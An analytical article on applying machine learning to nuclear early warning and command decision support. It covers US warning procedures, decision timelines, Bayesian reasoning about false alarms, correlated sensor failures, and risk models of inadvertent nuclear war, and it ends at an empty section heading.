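# Machine learning in nuclear early warning and command decision support

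## How a missile warning reaches a decision

Nuclear early warning is the detection of a nuclear attack before its weapons arrive. The United States and Russia have run satellites and radars for this purpose since the Cold War, and China has built similar infrastructure more recently. Command staffs watch the sensors, judge whether a launch threatens their country, and report their judgement to whoever can authorise the use of nuclear weapons. Together, the sensors, people, procedures and links involved are called nuclear command, control and communications (NC3). The American network alone has about 250 separate systems on the ground, in the air and in space, according to an estimate in the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026).

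In machine learning, a program derives its behaviour from examples instead of following steps that a programmer wrote. Engineers could apply it at several points between sensor and decision, from distinguishing rocket exhaust from sunlight to drafting the options that a head of state would see. The accuracy each tool would need depends on what people at that point do with its output and how many minutes they have.

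Specialists distinguish tactical warning, which is notice that an attack has been launched, from strategic warning, which is notice that one may be coming in hours, days or longer. Staffs measure tactical warning in minutes. A suspected missile launch falls under tactical warning, and the American procedure for handling one is the best documented, but it is a poor guide to other countries' procedures. Saltini, Mishra and Reiner (2025), in *Nuclear Command, Control & Communications (NC3)*, stress how much the nuclear states differ in scale, doctrine and civilian oversight.

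### From a heat source to a judgement

Suppose an intercontinental ballistic missile (ICBM) is launched from a silo in Russia. Its engines burn for a few minutes, and infrared satellites detect the heat. Crews at a ground station in Colorado receive the data and then follow written procedures. One set of these procedures, Strategic Instruction 534-16, is partly public. US Strategic Command, the headquarters responsible for American nuclear forces, issued it in September 2011, and the Nautilus Institute, a research group, obtained a redacted copy in 2018 under the Freedom of Information Act. *Analysis of USSTRATCOM Strategic Instruction 534-16* (Hayes, 2026), written by the institute's director, examines the document closely.

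Hayes cautions that Strategic Command may have superseded the instruction, and at least one part of the arrangement has changed since. Under a U.S. Space Force directive (2022), sensor crews send their data to missile warning centres that belong to US Space Command, which is separate from Strategic Command, and to the North American Aerospace Defense Command (NORAD), which the United States and Canada run together. The older instruction still gives the clearest account of the three roles that make up warning.

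Detection means picking out a real event, such as a missile launch or a nuclear explosion, from a background that includes the aurora, solar glare, interference and known satellites. Discrimination means deciding which real events threaten American interests, mainly from where they started and which way they are heading. Satellite launches and test shots into empty ocean, for example, are real but harmless. According to Hayes, the Colorado station usually handles six to twenty missiles in a quiet shift, and hundreds in a day during a regional war. Notification means sending the result to command centres, by computer link or by voice, with details of who did what, when and where.

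Strategic Command noted that each role on this list has a rate of anomalous reports, meaning reports that do not correspond to a real event. Engineers can adjust the balance between doing the role well and producing such reports, but the possibility of an anomalous report "can never be eliminated", which matters a good deal for any learned system. A crew that tries to catch every dim launch will also mistake glare for a launch more often.

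The Pentagon sets that adjustment differently for different users. For missiles that could strike North America, the instruction requires warning that is timely, accurate, continuous and "unambiguous". This is called strategic missile warning, after the type of weapon. For shorter-range missiles aimed at forces or allies in one region, commanders adopted a doctrine called "assured" warning. Because these missiles have short flights and troops need every second to take cover, the doctrine puts speed ahead of certainty, "accepting the increased likelihood of false event reports". The trade is easy to defend because a false report in the regional chain only sends soldiers to a shelter unnecessarily.

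As Hayes points out, though, the same satellites and the same ground station feed both chains, so a data fault or software error can reach both at once. He also considers the demand for unambiguous information close to delusional, since information in a crisis is normally degraded. That may be harsh on a procedural document, but Strategic Command does want to send unambiguous information upward, and the satellites cannot supply it. A person or program has to turn a doubtful signal into a firm label along the way.

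The procedures also include simple safeguards against operator slips. In peacetime, an operator in the regional system must take two separate actions, in effect pressing the release button twice, to send a missile report. In a crisis, the site commander may reduce this to one action, which weakens the safeguard when a mistaken report would do the most harm.

### Radar, commanders, president

American practice requires confirmation of an attack from two independent sources that work on different physical principles, usually infrared satellites and radar. This requirement, called dual phenomenology, guards against false alarms because sunlight on a cloud can fool a heat sensor but returns no radar echo, while a flock of birds or a radar fault can cause a false radar detection but gives off no rocket heat. Early-warning radars stand in Alaska, California, Massachusetts, Greenland and Britain.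 The radars cannot detect objects below the horizon, so they pick up a missile from Russia only when it is well into its flight.

This is a strong check on errors that arise in one kind of sensor. It is weaker against errors in the computers that combine the readings, where the American false alarms of 1979 and 1980 began. It also depends on more than one kind of sensor covering the same area. The 2011 instruction rates a sensor system "green" when it covers 75% or more of the threat area, so even systems rated green may leave some areas covered by only one kind of sensor.

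The next step is attack assessment, a judgement of whether the event is an attack, where it came from, how large it is, what types of weapon it includes and what they are likely to hit. NORAD's commander makes this judgement for North America. Human analysts first interpret the data and consider things no sensor measures, such as whether the world is in a crisis. Officers then check the warning in a conference, a telephone or video call in which they compare independent sources, according to *Presidential Decision Time Regarding Nuclear Weapons Employment* (Chambers, Warden and colleagues, 2019), a study that Congress requested. They usually hold one among themselves before involving the president, and some conferences end when the participants conclude that the warning was false.

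If these steps do not rule out the threat, the White House joins the call. Only the president can order the use of American nuclear weapons, a rule the Defense Department reaffirmed in 2024 (Knight-Boyle, *All the King's Weapons*, 2025). No one else has to approve the order. The head of Strategic Command describes the threat, explains the response options and their consequences, and recommends one. If the president had only minutes to decide, the options would be ones that planners had prepared long before. With hours or days, planners could adapt them or write new ones. The president may also choose to wait.

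### How much time each step leaves

*The U.S. Nuclear Launch Decision Process* (Blair, 2019) gives the most detailed public timeline. Bruce Blair was a missile launch officer who became a leading critic of the posture he describes, and his timings are an expert's estimates, not official figures. He assumes a missile launched from Russian soil, with the first warheads landing after 27 to 30 minutes. The right-hand column below shows the time left between the end of each step and minute 27.

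| Minutes after launch | What happens | Minutes left |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | An infrared satellite detects the exhaust | 26 |
| 4 | Warning teams state their confidence in the threat: none, medium or high | 23 |
| 4–9 | If confidence is medium or high, staff notify the president and call advisers | 18 |
| 9–10 | The head of Strategic Command briefs the president | 17 |
| 10–15 | Ground radars detect the missiles; computers update the predicted targets | 12 |
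| 10–17 | The president deliberates | 10 |
| 17–17.5 | The president states a choice and proves identity with a code | 9.5 |
| 18–20 | The Pentagon's war room sends the launch order | 7 |
| 20–22 | Crews authenticate the order and send launch signals | 5 |
| 22–27 | American ICBMs leave their silos | 0 |

The last rows seem roughly consistent with an older figure. A 1975 report by the RAND research institute, cited by the National Security Archive (2019), estimated that the missiles would reach high altitude about seven minutes after the president's decision.

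In the middle rows, warning teams have to state their confidence at minute 4, and staff may wake the president, before any radar has detected anything. (Saltini and colleagues place the two-sensor requirement earlier, at the alert itself; it is unclear from open sources which is right.) Radar confirmation then arrives during the president's seven minutes of deliberation, perhaps at minute 10 but perhaps only at minute 15, which would leave two minutes to decide. Published estimates of decision time differ mostly in how much of this checking they count as part of the decision. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2024) reports analysts' figure of less than ten minutes, while Lewis, in *Is Launch Under Attack Feasible?*, allows two to three minutes at best once staff have ruled out a false alarm.

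Submarines leave less time for a decision because they can fire from much closer. On flat ground, a projectile launched at the most efficient angle stays in the air for √(2R/g) seconds, where R is the range in metres and g is the acceleration due to gravity, 9.8 metres per second squared. At a range of 2,000 kilometres, that is about 640 seconds, or just under eleven minutes, and the curve of the Earth adds roughly one more. Ten to fifteen minutes is therefore a reasonable estimate for a missile fired from a submarine off the coast, though a flatter path would shorten the flight.

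At minute 12 on Blair's schedule, the president has had the briefing for two minutes and the first American ICBM is ten minutes from leaving its silo. Radars that face the sea would detect a submarine's missile early in its flight, so confirmation could come sooner than in the table, but hardly soon enough to complete the sequence before the missile arrives. A missile would take somewhat longer to reach the silos, which lie far inland, than to reach Washington. Blair also expects that stealthy cruise missiles launched from submarines near the coast would escape detection for their whole flight. That would be a missed detection, a real attack that the system does not report. The opposite error is a false alarm, a report of an attack that did not happen.

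### Launch under attack

These minutes matter because of an option called launch under attack, which means launching nuclear forces after warning of an attack but before its warheads arrive. (Many writers say "launch on warning", and some of them mean the same thing.) Submarines at sea are very hard to find, and bombers can take off and later turn back, but missiles in silos cannot move, their locations are known, and they cannot be recalled after launch. If a large attack is on its way to the silos, the president can either launch those missiles before it arrives or lose them. A 1968 Strategic Air Command history, published by the National Security Archive, suggested firing on warning as the best military response to Soviet submarine missiles. Planners built the option into American war plans under Presidents Carter and Reagan.

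The only conclusive test of a missile warning is to wait about half an hour and see whether warheads explode. A state prepared to absorb an attack before retaliating can wait, but one that launches under attack must act on its sensors and the people who read them. Lewis notes that no one can countermand the launch order afterwards if the alarm proves false. A false alarm that passed every check would then start a nuclear war. Raising the threshold for reporting an attack is not enough to make the system safe, because a missed or late warning could mean the loss of the silos and perhaps the president.

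How likely is it that a president would use the option? Chambers and colleagues argue that it is very unlikely. Successive administrations have had a policy of not relying on launch under attack. A small attack on the silos would leave hundreds of other missiles, and even a very large one would leave the submarines, so the pressure to fire within minutes would be high only if an enemy seemed to be destroying most of the force at a stroke. They also observe that officers recognised every past false warning before it came to a presidential decision. Critics of the posture answer that the pressure of time could itself produce an accidental war. The reassurance about submarines seems to me-

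rit real weight, since it removes the main reason to hurry. The record of past alarms carries less, because peacetime gave officers good grounds for doubt. Chambers and colleagues themselves place the greater risk in the middle of a war, when leaders with damaged sensors and little time could misread what an enemy had done or meant to do.

### Rules, learned models and confidence

Early warning has used automation since at least the late 1950s, when the American air-defence system SAGE linked radars to control centres through one of the first computer networks (Cortino and Murphy, 2026, *The United States’ Nuclear Command, Control, and Communications (NC3) Operations*). Warning software has mostly been rule-based since then. According to Saltini and colleagues, current systems generate an alert when processed data exceed a preset threshold, for example when they show a strong enough heat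 signature or a ballistic path. An engineer chose the threshold, and other engineers can read it, question it and predict what the software will do with a given input.

A classifier is a program that assigns each input to one of several categories, such as "missile", "aircraft" or "glare". It can follow rules, or it can learn from training data, a collection of past examples labelled with the right answers. A very small learned classifier might use only the brightness and duration of a heat source. It computes z = a × brightness + b × duration + c, then converts z into a number between 0 and 1 with the formula 1/(1 + e^(−z)). If z is 0 the result is 0.5, and if z is 3 it is about 0.95. A training procedure sets a, b and c by starting with arbitrary values, comparing the results with the right answers, and adjusting the values a little at a time to reduce the errors. Modern models have millions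 or billions of such values, and an engineer can learn very little from reading them, so the engineer has to test the model to find out how it behaves.

The result, 0.95 in the example, is a confidence score. It can be read as a probability only if the model is well calibrated, meaning that of the events it scores at 90%, nine in ten should be real. Training does not guarantee calibration, and even a well-calibrated model can lose it through distribution shift, a difference between the data it was trained on and the data it receives in use. For nuclear warning, engineers can collect data from test flights, space launches and regional wars, but no one has recordings of a large nuclear attack. They have to rely on simulation for the event that matters most, and a real attack may differ from the simulation.

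Even when a trained classifier produces the score, someone has to decide how high it must be before a report goes out. This is the adjustment Strategic Command described in 2011. The same classifier could use a low threshold for the regional chain and a high one for the North American chain.

Language models are a different kind of learned program, trained on very large amounts of text to predict the next fragment of a word from those before it. Further training teaches them to follow instructions. They produce text, such as a summary of fifty intelligence reports, an answer to a question, or a proposed plan. This text has no confidence score attached, and any confident phrasing in it is also predicted text, which may not match how often the model is right.

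### Five tasks

Machine learning could enter the chain at five places. No public source gives a complete official list, so the division below follows the steps a warning passes through.

| Task | Input | Output | Who receives it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classify an event | Infrared brightness, position and motion; later, radar data | A category with a confidence score | Crews at ground stations and missile warning centres |
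| Estimate the attack's scale | All current detections from all sensors | Number and types of missiles, likely targets, arrival times | NORAD's commander and staff |
| Infer intent | Intelligence reports, force movements, political events, the pattern of an attack | A probability or written judgement of what the adversary plans or wants | Intelligence analysts and senior advisers |
| Predict damage | Weapon power and accuracy, target strength, population, weather | Expected destruction and casualties | Strategic Command's planners, who brief the president |
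| Prepare response options | The four outputs above, available forces, the president's aims | A short list of options with expected consequences | Strategic Command's head and the president's advisers |

Classification is the narrowest task and the closest to what learned models do elsewhere. Besides separating real warnings from false ones, it identifies the missile's type, and the 2011 instruction warns that different types set off different actions higher up. The instruction lists "mistyping" among its reporting errors, for instance reporting a regional missile as one that belongs to the North American chain.

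Estimating the scale of an attack is partly physics, since software can calculate where a ballistic missile will land from its path. Counting the missiles is harder. Programs join successive detections into a track, which they treat as one moving object, and they can join them wrongly. The instruction also lists an error called a "double release", in which a single missile is reported under two track numbers and appears on a screen as two. A learned model might associate detections better than older software, or separate warheads from decoys, but its mistakes would change the apparent size of the attack, which most affects whether a president feels any need to hurry.

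No sensor measures intent. Most of the evidence for it arrives before a launch, as strategic warning, and is largely language, such as intercepted messages, diplomatic reports and public statements. Language models are obvious candidates for analysing this evidence, as is statistical forecasting. These tools could give decision-makers more time than any improvement in the sensors, because a staff that saw a crisis coming days ahead would begin its work before a missile warning arrived. Chambers and colleagues thought American attention to such indicators had declined since the Cold War and recommended rebuilding it. But analysts already use the international situation to judge whether a warning is genuine, so a mistaken forecast of attack would make a false alarm look plausible.

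Damage prediction covers both what the incoming weapons will destroy and what a reply would destroy. Planners express part of this as damage expectancy, the estimated probability that a weapon achieves a specified level of damage to its target. In Blair's schedule, the president receives a briefing of about one minute, which describes the consequences mainly through estimates of civilian deaths in Russia. A learned model could produce such figures faster than a full physical simulation, but the president would have no means of checking them.

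Preparing options is a function of decision-support systems, the military's term for software that organises information, predicts outcomes or proposes options for a person who decides. In 2019 the Air Force was already leading work on a display tool for the president and advisers, because the most hurried conferences relied on voice or video alone. Ranking options or writing new ones during a crisis is a larger step than displaying them on a map, because whoever drafts a short list has already ruled out the other choices.

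## Theory: what error rates imply for a warning system

How strongly an alarm indicates an attack depends on how often the system detects real attacks, how often it raises false alarms, and how likely an attack was before the alarm. Probability theory gives a way to combine these numbers, whether the system uses a fixed threshold or a learned classifier. The method needs no classified data, but it does not provide the numbers themselves, so the examples below use invented ones unless they name a source.

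### What an alarm is worth

Let A stand for an attack today and S for an alarm. The probability that both happen is P(A) × P(S | A), where P(S | A) means the probability of an alarm given an attack. It is also P(S) × P(A | S). Setting the two equal gives P(A | S) = P(A) × P(S | A) / P(S), and the same steps give a matching formula for "no attack". Dividing one formula by the other cancels P(S):

P(A | S) / P(not A | S) = [P(A) / P(not A)] × [P(S | A) / P(S | not A)]

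This is Bayes' rule in odds form. The left side is the odds of an attack after an alarm. The first bracket is the prior odds, meaning the odds before any sensor report, which express how often attacks happen (the base rate). The second is the likelihood ratio, which is how many times more likely an alarm is on a day with an attack than on a day without one.

A hypothetical detector catches 99% of attacks and gives a false alarm on 1 in 10,000 days without an attack, so its likelihood ratio is 0.99 / 0.0001, or 9,900. If the prior chance of attack on a given day is 1 in 100,000, or roughly once in 274 years, an alarm raises the odds of attack from 1:99,999 to about 0.1:1, a probability of about 9%. The probability stays low despite the high likelihood ratio because attacks are so rare. Ten million such days would contain 100 attacks, and the detector would give 99 true alarms and about 1,000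 false ones, so about ten in eleven alarms would be false.

Now suppose the same alarm sounds in a crisis, when the prior chance is 1 in 100. The prior odds are 1 to 99, the alarm raises them to 100 to 1, and the probability of attack is about 99%. (One in 100 per day is a grim figure but not an absurd one. Over the 13 days of the Cuban missile crisis it would add up to a 12% chance of attack.)

The detector and its signal are identical in both cases, so the difference between 9% and 99% comes entirely from an assumption about politics. To reach 99% in calm times, engineers would have to cut false alarms a thousandfold, to one in about 27,000 years. Detecting every attack instead of 99% of them would hardly help, because it would raise the likelihood ratio only from 9,900 to 10,000. In *False Alarms, True Dangers?*, Barrett also emphasizes politics, treating tension between the United States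 and Russia as the underlying factor in all his scenarios of inadvertent war.

No one can measure the prior, though. *Bayesian Updating of the Probability of Nuclear Attack* defines probability as a degree of belief and warns that the figures may be "fuzzy" because the evidence behind them is thin. An officer who thinks the calm figure and the crisis figure equally likely has an average prior of about 1 in 200. After an alarm, that officer should put the probability of attack at 98%, almost as high as if the officer were certain there was a crisis.

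### Two errors and one threshold

Strategic Command's 2011 instruction, as Hayes quotes it, names the two errors a regional warning crew can make. Reporting a launch that did not occur is a "false report", which the crew must cancel at once, and failing to release a report of a real launch is a "mission failure". The statistical terms "Type I" and "Type II" are less helpful because their meaning depends on the analyst's starting assumption. *The Probability of Accidental Nuclear War* (Marsh 1985), a thesis at the US Naval Postgraduate School, calls the missed attack a Type I error and the false alarm a Type II error, but an analyst who starts by assuming no attack would reverse the labels.

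Marsh also writes that no one can lower the probability of one error without raising the other. That holds for a given detector. Suppose a classifier gives every heat source a score, that harmless sources average 0 and real launches average 4, and that both sets of scores follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. Moving the threshold then has these effects:

| Score needed for a report | False alarms per 1,000 harmless sources | Missed launches per 1,000 |
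|---|---|---|
| 1 | 159 | 1 |
| 2 | 23 | 23 |
| 3 | 1 | 159 |

A better classifier can reduce both false alarms and missed launches. If it raised the average score for launches to 6, a threshold of 3 would give a false alarm rate and a missed launch rate of about 1 in 1,000 each. Machine learning might offer this greater separation, but a developer can demonstrate it only by reporting both error rates, because raising the old classifier's threshold from 2 to 3 would also reduce false alarms, while missing more launches.

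Accuracy, the share of all answers that are correct, is an even worse measure. If attacks occur on 1 day in 100,000, a program that never reports anything is wrong only on those days. The hypothetical detector from the first example is wrong on about 1 day in 10,000, nearly always because of a false alarm. The program that never reports anything therefore makes about a tenth as many errors, even though it misses every attack.

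The same software's error rate can also look very different depending on whether it is given per image, per event, per day or, as in some engineering tests, as the number of false tracks per real launch. For example, a satellite might see 1,000 heat sources a day. To limit false alarms to 1 day in 10,000, its classifier could mistake only 1 source in 10 million for a launch.

The simplest rule for setting the threshold is to act when the odds of attack exceed the harm of acting wrongly divided by the harm of wrongly doing nothing. If an unnecessary trip to the shelter does a thousandth of the harm of failing to take cover, troops should run at odds of 1 to 1,000. If a mistaken nuclear launch is a hundred times worse than losing the chance to launch, a president needs odds of 100 to 1. The argument of Chambers and colleagues about submarines applies here, because forces that survive an attack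 make waiting less harmful and so raise the odds a president should demand.

The choice of launch policy involves the same trade-off. *Warning Systems and Defense Policy* (Paté-Cornell and Neu, 1985) compares four policies, ranging from launching only after warheads explode to launching on the first warning. For each policy, it proposes a way to compute the probability of an accidental strike and the probability that malfunction or destruction would leave the country unable to respond.

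### When two sensors share a cause

Dual phenomenology, the requirement for both infrared and radar evidence of an attack, is meant to reduce false alarms by multiplying two small probabilities. If each sensor gives a false alarm on 1 day in 1,000, and the two are independent, both do so on 1 day in 1,000,000. The requirement also means missing a few more attacks, because two sensors that each catch 99% will both catch about 98%.

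Suppose instead that 5% of the infrared sensor's false alarms come from something that also triggers the radar alarm. The joint rate is then 0.001 × (0.05 + 0.95 × 0.001), or about 51 in a million. That is roughly 50 times the rate for independent alarms, and almost all of it comes from the shared 5%. If engineers made each sensor ten times less prone to false alarms but left the 5% unchanged, the ratio would grow to about 500.

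An officer who overlooked the shared cause would greatly overestimate the chance of attack after a double alarm. With the calm prior of 1 in 100,000, that chance would be 91% if the sensors were independent, but it is 16% with the shared 5%.

Marsh's thesis shows how much an estimate of the risk of accidental war can depend on whether false alarms are independent. NORAD was then calling about one serious false-alarm conference a year, so Marsh estimated an expected wait of no less than one year before an accidental war if a single low-confidence warning sufficed for a launch. If two kinds of sensor had to agree, two false alarms would have to fall within 27 minutes of each other. A year has 525,600 minutes, and dividing by 27 gives an expected wait of 19,467 years. This calculation treats alarms as unrelated events scattered at random through the year, which is close to the best case, although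 Marsh called it a worst case because it pooled the alarms from both kinds of sensor. If one alarm in twenty came from a fault that reached both sensor systems, the expected wait would be about 20 years.

A learned model could easily become such a fault. Suppose a model receives both feeds and computes z = 8 × heat + 2 × radar − 5, where each input is 1 if the signal is present and 0 if it is absent. It then converts z to a score between 0 and 1, as described in the previous section. Heat and radar together score 0.99, and heat alone scores 0.95. If the threshold for a report is 0.9, sunlight on a cloud would trigger a report without any radar echo, and the screen would show one confident result labelled as a fusion of two sensors.

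Ordinary training does not prevent a model that combines two signals from relying mainly on one. Real launches usually produce both signals, so the model can get its training examples right by relying on whichever is easier to use. The late arrival of radar data makes this worse, because a developer who wants an early score has to train the model to give high scores before it has any radar input. The combined model has a single false-alarm rate, so there is no second rate to multiply it by.

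Separate models can preserve the check. One team would train a classifier on infrared data and another would train one on radar data, using different software, and a fixed rule that anyone can read would require an event to pass both. Crews at the sensor sites would keep displays that bypass both models. In the false alarms Marsh counted, NORAD could tell that its computers were wrong because the sites' own displays showed no sign of a launch. The drawback is that two separate models would discard a dim plume and a faint echo that a fused model can combine. A fused model could therefore flag events and leave confirmation to the separate models.

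Two models may still fail together if their developers trained them on the same simulated attacks. Horowitz, Scharre and Velez-Green (2019) noted in *A Stable Nuclear Future?* that an adversary could feed neural networks doctored data to make them commit confident errors, and that the networks then in wide use shared this weakness. To exploit it here, an adversary would have to fool a satellite and a radar at the same time, which is much harder than fooling one and harder than corrupting a single program that reads both.

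Political judgement can also take the place of a sensor. *Analyzing and Reducing the Risks of Inadvertent Nuclear War* (Barrett, Baum and Hostetler, 2013) quotes Blair's description of NORAD's Cold War practice. In effect, NORAD gave equal weight to infrared satellites, ground radars and strategic intelligence, and any two were enough for high confidence, so in a crisis one sensor would be enough. Bayes' rule partly supports this practice. With the invented figures above, an alarm from one sensor in a crisis implies the same 91% probability of attack as alarms from two independent sensors in calm times. But if the intelligence is wrong and the true prior is still 1 in 100,000, the single alarm implies a probability of about 1%.

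A tool that forecasts attacks could do harm even if it processes no sensor data. A language model that reads message traffic might raise its estimate because officers are already discussing an alarm, and staff would then count one event twice. *Probabilistic Warnings in National Security Crises* describes a similar problem, in which an analyst must weigh signals that may be independent or correlated before deciding whether to alert a leader or wait.

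Barrett and colleagues also report that NORAD worried saboteurs might cause a sensor outage, and that in a crisis it would treat the loss of a sensor to presumed hostile action as a positive sign of attack. If a classifier crashed during a crisis, NORAD could mistake the software failure for hostile action.

### How much testing can prove

Suppose engineers run n independent trials and see no failures. If the true failure rate is p, the chance of this result is (1 − p)^n. The 95% upper bound on p is the value at which that chance falls to 5%, or (1 − p)^n = 0.05. Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) ≈ −3.0, and since ln(1 − p) is close to −p when p is small, the bound is about 3/n. A single failure raises it to about 4.7/n.

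To show with 95% confidence that a detector gives false alarms on no more than 1 day in 10,000, its makers would need 30,000 days, or 82 years, without a false alarm. Showing a joint rate of 1 in 1,000,000 for two sensors would take 3 million days. Developers can shorten the wait by replaying archived data, but only if the trials are independent and resemble what the system will meet. A thousand frames of one sunset are not independent, so they don't count as a thousand trials. The count must also start again after a software update that changes the model's behaviour.

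The rate of missed attacks is harder to measure. Showing that a detector misses no more than 1% of large nuclear attacks would require data from about 300 of them, and none has ever occurred.

Simulation can supply millions of those trials. It lets engineers stage attacks, combine rare faults, and repeat a scenario with the sun at different angles. A failure found in a realistic simulation is useful because engineers can find its cause and fix it. A record without failures is less useful because the 3/n bound then applies to the simulator. The real failure rate can be as high as the rate within simulated conditions plus the chance that a real event falls outside them. If 1 real event in 1,000 is of a kind no one thought to simulate, 3 million runs without a failure cannot bring the bound below 1 in 1,000 without further argument.

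Engineers can check a simulator's ballistic paths against real flights and its simulated glare against archived glare, but they have no comparable check on how it models an enemy's attempts to deceive the system. Simulation therefore helps more with the physics of a missile than with the behaviour of the people who launch it, even though adding more runs makes both look equally well tested.

### Models of inadvertent war

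Several researchers have tried to estimate the risk that a false alarm leads to war. In *Accidental Nuclear War*, Wallace, Crissey and Sennott (1986) modelled what follows an alarm and concluded that in a major crisis leaders would have almost no time to tell a false alarm from a real one unless they adopted launch on warning. Assuming launch on warning and using NORAD's figures on false alarms, they estimated about a 50% chance of an alarm severe enough to trigger an attack during a lengthy crisis.

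The risk depends mainly on whether an alarm is resolved before time runs out. Models in this family assume that alarms arrive at random and that the time needed to resolve one follows an exponential distribution. If the average is y minutes and leaders have w minutes, the share of alarms still unresolved at the deadline is e^(−w/y). Suppose 12 alarms occur in a month-long crisis and each takes a minute to resolve on average. If leaders have three minutes, 5% of alarms outlast the deadline, and the chance of at least one such alarm in the month is about 45%. If they have five minutes, that chance falls to about 8%.

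Small changes in resolution time therefore have large effects, which is the strongest theoretical argument for automation. A tool that halved the average resolution time would cut the 45% to about 3%, a far greater reduction than halving the number of alarms would bring. The tool would also have to resolve alarms correctly, because this calculation would favor a tool that quickly dismissed every alarm, including those caused by a real attack.

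The chief weakness of the 50% figure is that readers can easily mistake it for a probability of war. The figure is conditional on a crisis, and Barrett and colleagues point out that Wallace and colleagues did not estimate how likely a crisis was. An unresolved alarm also does not trigger a launch by itself. Marsh had already criticized a 1984 forerunner by Sennott and Crissey for counting routine conferences as false alarms and assuming automatic retaliation once time ran out. Marsh attributed the rising number of conferences to more sensitive sensors, more Soviet tests and revised criteria for calling a conference.

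Barrett and colleagues built a fuller model using a fault tree, a diagram that breaks an unwanted event into the combinations of causes that could produce it. The model adds the yearly rates of causes when any one of them is enough, and multiplies when several conditions must hold together. An ordinary false alarm leads to war only if a second sensor appears to confirm it, officers escalate it to a conference with the president, and the president decides to launch. In a crisis, an alarm from a single sensor can also reach the president if no one resolves it in time. A separate branch covers a terrorist nuclear attack that resembles an attack by the other country.

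For most inputs the authors chose a range instead of a single number. The yearly probability of a US–Russian crisis runs from 0 to 0.06, with 0.02 as the likeliest value, which corresponds to counting Cuba as the only such crisis in 50 years. A crisis lasts 13 to 30 days. False-alarm rates come from NORAD's conference counts for 1977 to 1983. A computer then drew 10,000 sets of inputs and calculated the yearly probability of inadvertent war for each. The June 2013 preprint, from which the published version differs significantly, gives these results:

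| Assumption | Mean | Median | 90% range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leaders might launch in calm or crisis | 0.02 | 0.009 | 0.0002 to 0.07 |
| Leaders might launch only in a crisis | 0.01 | 0.003 | 0.00001 to 0.05 |

Crises account for about half the risk in the first row, even though the inputs imply that the two countries spend, on average, about one day in 640 in a crisis. A warning tool's good performance on ordinary days may therefore be very little evidence of how well it would perform in a crisis.

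If both countries credibly kept their missile submarines far from each other's coasts, which would lengthen the shortest flight times, the model's median would fall from 0.009 to 0.003. Reducing false alarms lowers the risk less than proportionally. This is partly an artefact, because the model estimates the chance that officers will promote an alarm from the number they have seen without promoting it, and fewer past alarms make that estimate less certain. But Bayes' rule suggests that the effect is also partly real, because each false alarm is more believable when false alarms are rare.

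The weakest input is the probability that a president would launch. Barrett and colleagues knew of one case in which a leader explicitly considered launching after a false warning, in Russia in 1995, and no launch followed. For events that have never happened, they first treat every probability from 0 to 1 as equally likely, then update on the record. After n cases without a launch, this method gives an average probability of 1/(n + 2). With one case, that is one in three, a figure that comes almost entirely from the starting assumption. They acknowledge that the method is better at giving ranges than best estimates.

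They acknowledge other limits. Their alarm data were three decades old, and they treat Russian procedures as equivalent to American ones and assume that most inputs are uncorrelated. They think some inputs are too high, including the chance of a crisis, but that the model may understate the total risk because it leaves out many ways to fail. The historical record is only a weak check, since the 37 years without an inadvertent war from 1975 to 2012 are consistent with a risk of up to 8% a year, by the bound from the previous section.

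Lundgren (2013), in *What Are the Odds?*, put the expected probability of nuclear war through crisis, accident or conventional war at more than 50% over 66 years, or about 1% a year if 50% is spread evenly. Barrett and colleagues quote a figure of the same order from Martin Hellman for all causes of war between the two countries. This agreement is not strong confirmation, because Barrett and colleagues took their crisis probability from Hellman and all these estimates must draw on the same short history. Like sensors that share a cause of error, they are not independent. Baum, de Neufville and Barrett (2018), in *A Model For The Probability Of Nuclear War*, later set out 14 scenarios but declined to calculate a total probability because experts disagree about how close past incidents came to nuclear war.

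That restraint seems right. Hellman argues in *Probabilistic Risk Assessment* that the method can reveal paths to war that would otherwise be missed, and this is a better reason to build such models than the totals they produce. The models show that decision time and crisis behaviour matter, and analysts can add a new tool to them and ask what it would change.

### Normal accidents and high reliability

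All these calculations assume that someone can list the ways a system might fail, which the sociologist Charles Perrow doubted. In *Normal Accidents* (1984), he argued that serious accidents are inevitable over time in systems that combine interactive complexity with tight coupling. He called these accidents "normal" because they are inherent in the system, however rare. Interactive complexity means that parts affect one another in ways that designers did not foresee and operators cannot quickly see. Tight coupling means that each step follows the last too fast for anyone to intervene. A warning network that must turn faint signals into a launch decision in minutes has a good deal of both.

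Researchers at Berkeley, including Todd La Porte and Karlene Roberts, studied organisations that seemed to contradict this pessimism, such as aircraft carriers and air traffic control, which do dangerous work with few disasters. Their studies led to high-reliability theory, which credits this record to leaders who put safety first, backup people and equipment, constant training, and a habit of learning from small errors. On this view, skilled organisations can build a reliable system from unreliable parts.

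In *The Limits of Safety* (1993), the political scientist Scott Sagan tested the theories against the history of American nuclear forces. He worked out what each theory predicted and then searched the archives for evidence. The absence of any accidental war fitted high-reliability theory, but the near-accidents he found, and the ways organisations explained them away, fitted Perrow's theory better, and Sagan largely sided with Perrow.

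In 1968 a B-52 carrying hydrogen bombs crashed near the early-warning radar at Thule in Greenland. Such flights were partly meant as a backup, watching the radar station so that commanders could distinguish an attack on it from a broken communications link. The crash caused no nuclear explosion, but one could have destroyed the radar and the link together and looked like the start of a Soviet attack. The backup had created a new way to produce a false alarm, which a calculation multiplying the failure rates of independent parts would have left out.

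Defenders of high reliability can reply that the safeguards on the bombs worked. A Hudson Institute paper borrows Sagan's phrase "the catch 22 of close calls" for this impasse, in which each incident is evidence both that the system catches errors and that luck will run out. Statistics cannot settle the disagreement. If a country has had ten serious false alarms and caught them all, the 95% upper bound on the chance of failing to catch the next one is 26%. That record is consistent with both an optimist's estimate of one in a thousand and a pessimist's estimate of one in five. The record itself is also uncertain. Podvig (2025) describes documentary evidence on accidents as virtually nonexistent, though he is fairly confident that the most serious incidents are known.

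The two theories give different advice about learned models, and both are useful. A high-reliability theorist would point to commercial aviation and nuclear power plants, where automation has improved safety, according to Horowitz and colleagues. The theorist would want crews to rehearse with the model until they knew how it tends to behave. Perrow's followers would ask what the model connects that was previously separate, and whether an officer could trace a strange result to its source in the time available. Their objection is strongest against the fused classifier, because it adds hidden interactions and removes an independent check.

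The argument is weaker against a tool that only helps staff resolve alarms faster, because the extra minutes loosen the coupling. But that happens only if staff use the time to check the alarm, for example by telephoning the radar site, rather than to brief the president sooner.

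## Engineering tests: classifying launches from sensor data

An infrared warning satellite measures how much light falls on each pixel of its sensor. Software has to work out from these measurements whether something is burning, whether it moves like a rocket, what kind of rocket it is, where it started and where it will land. Each step is a separate estimate with its own error rates, and engineers usually test one step at a time.

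### From pixels to a predicted impact

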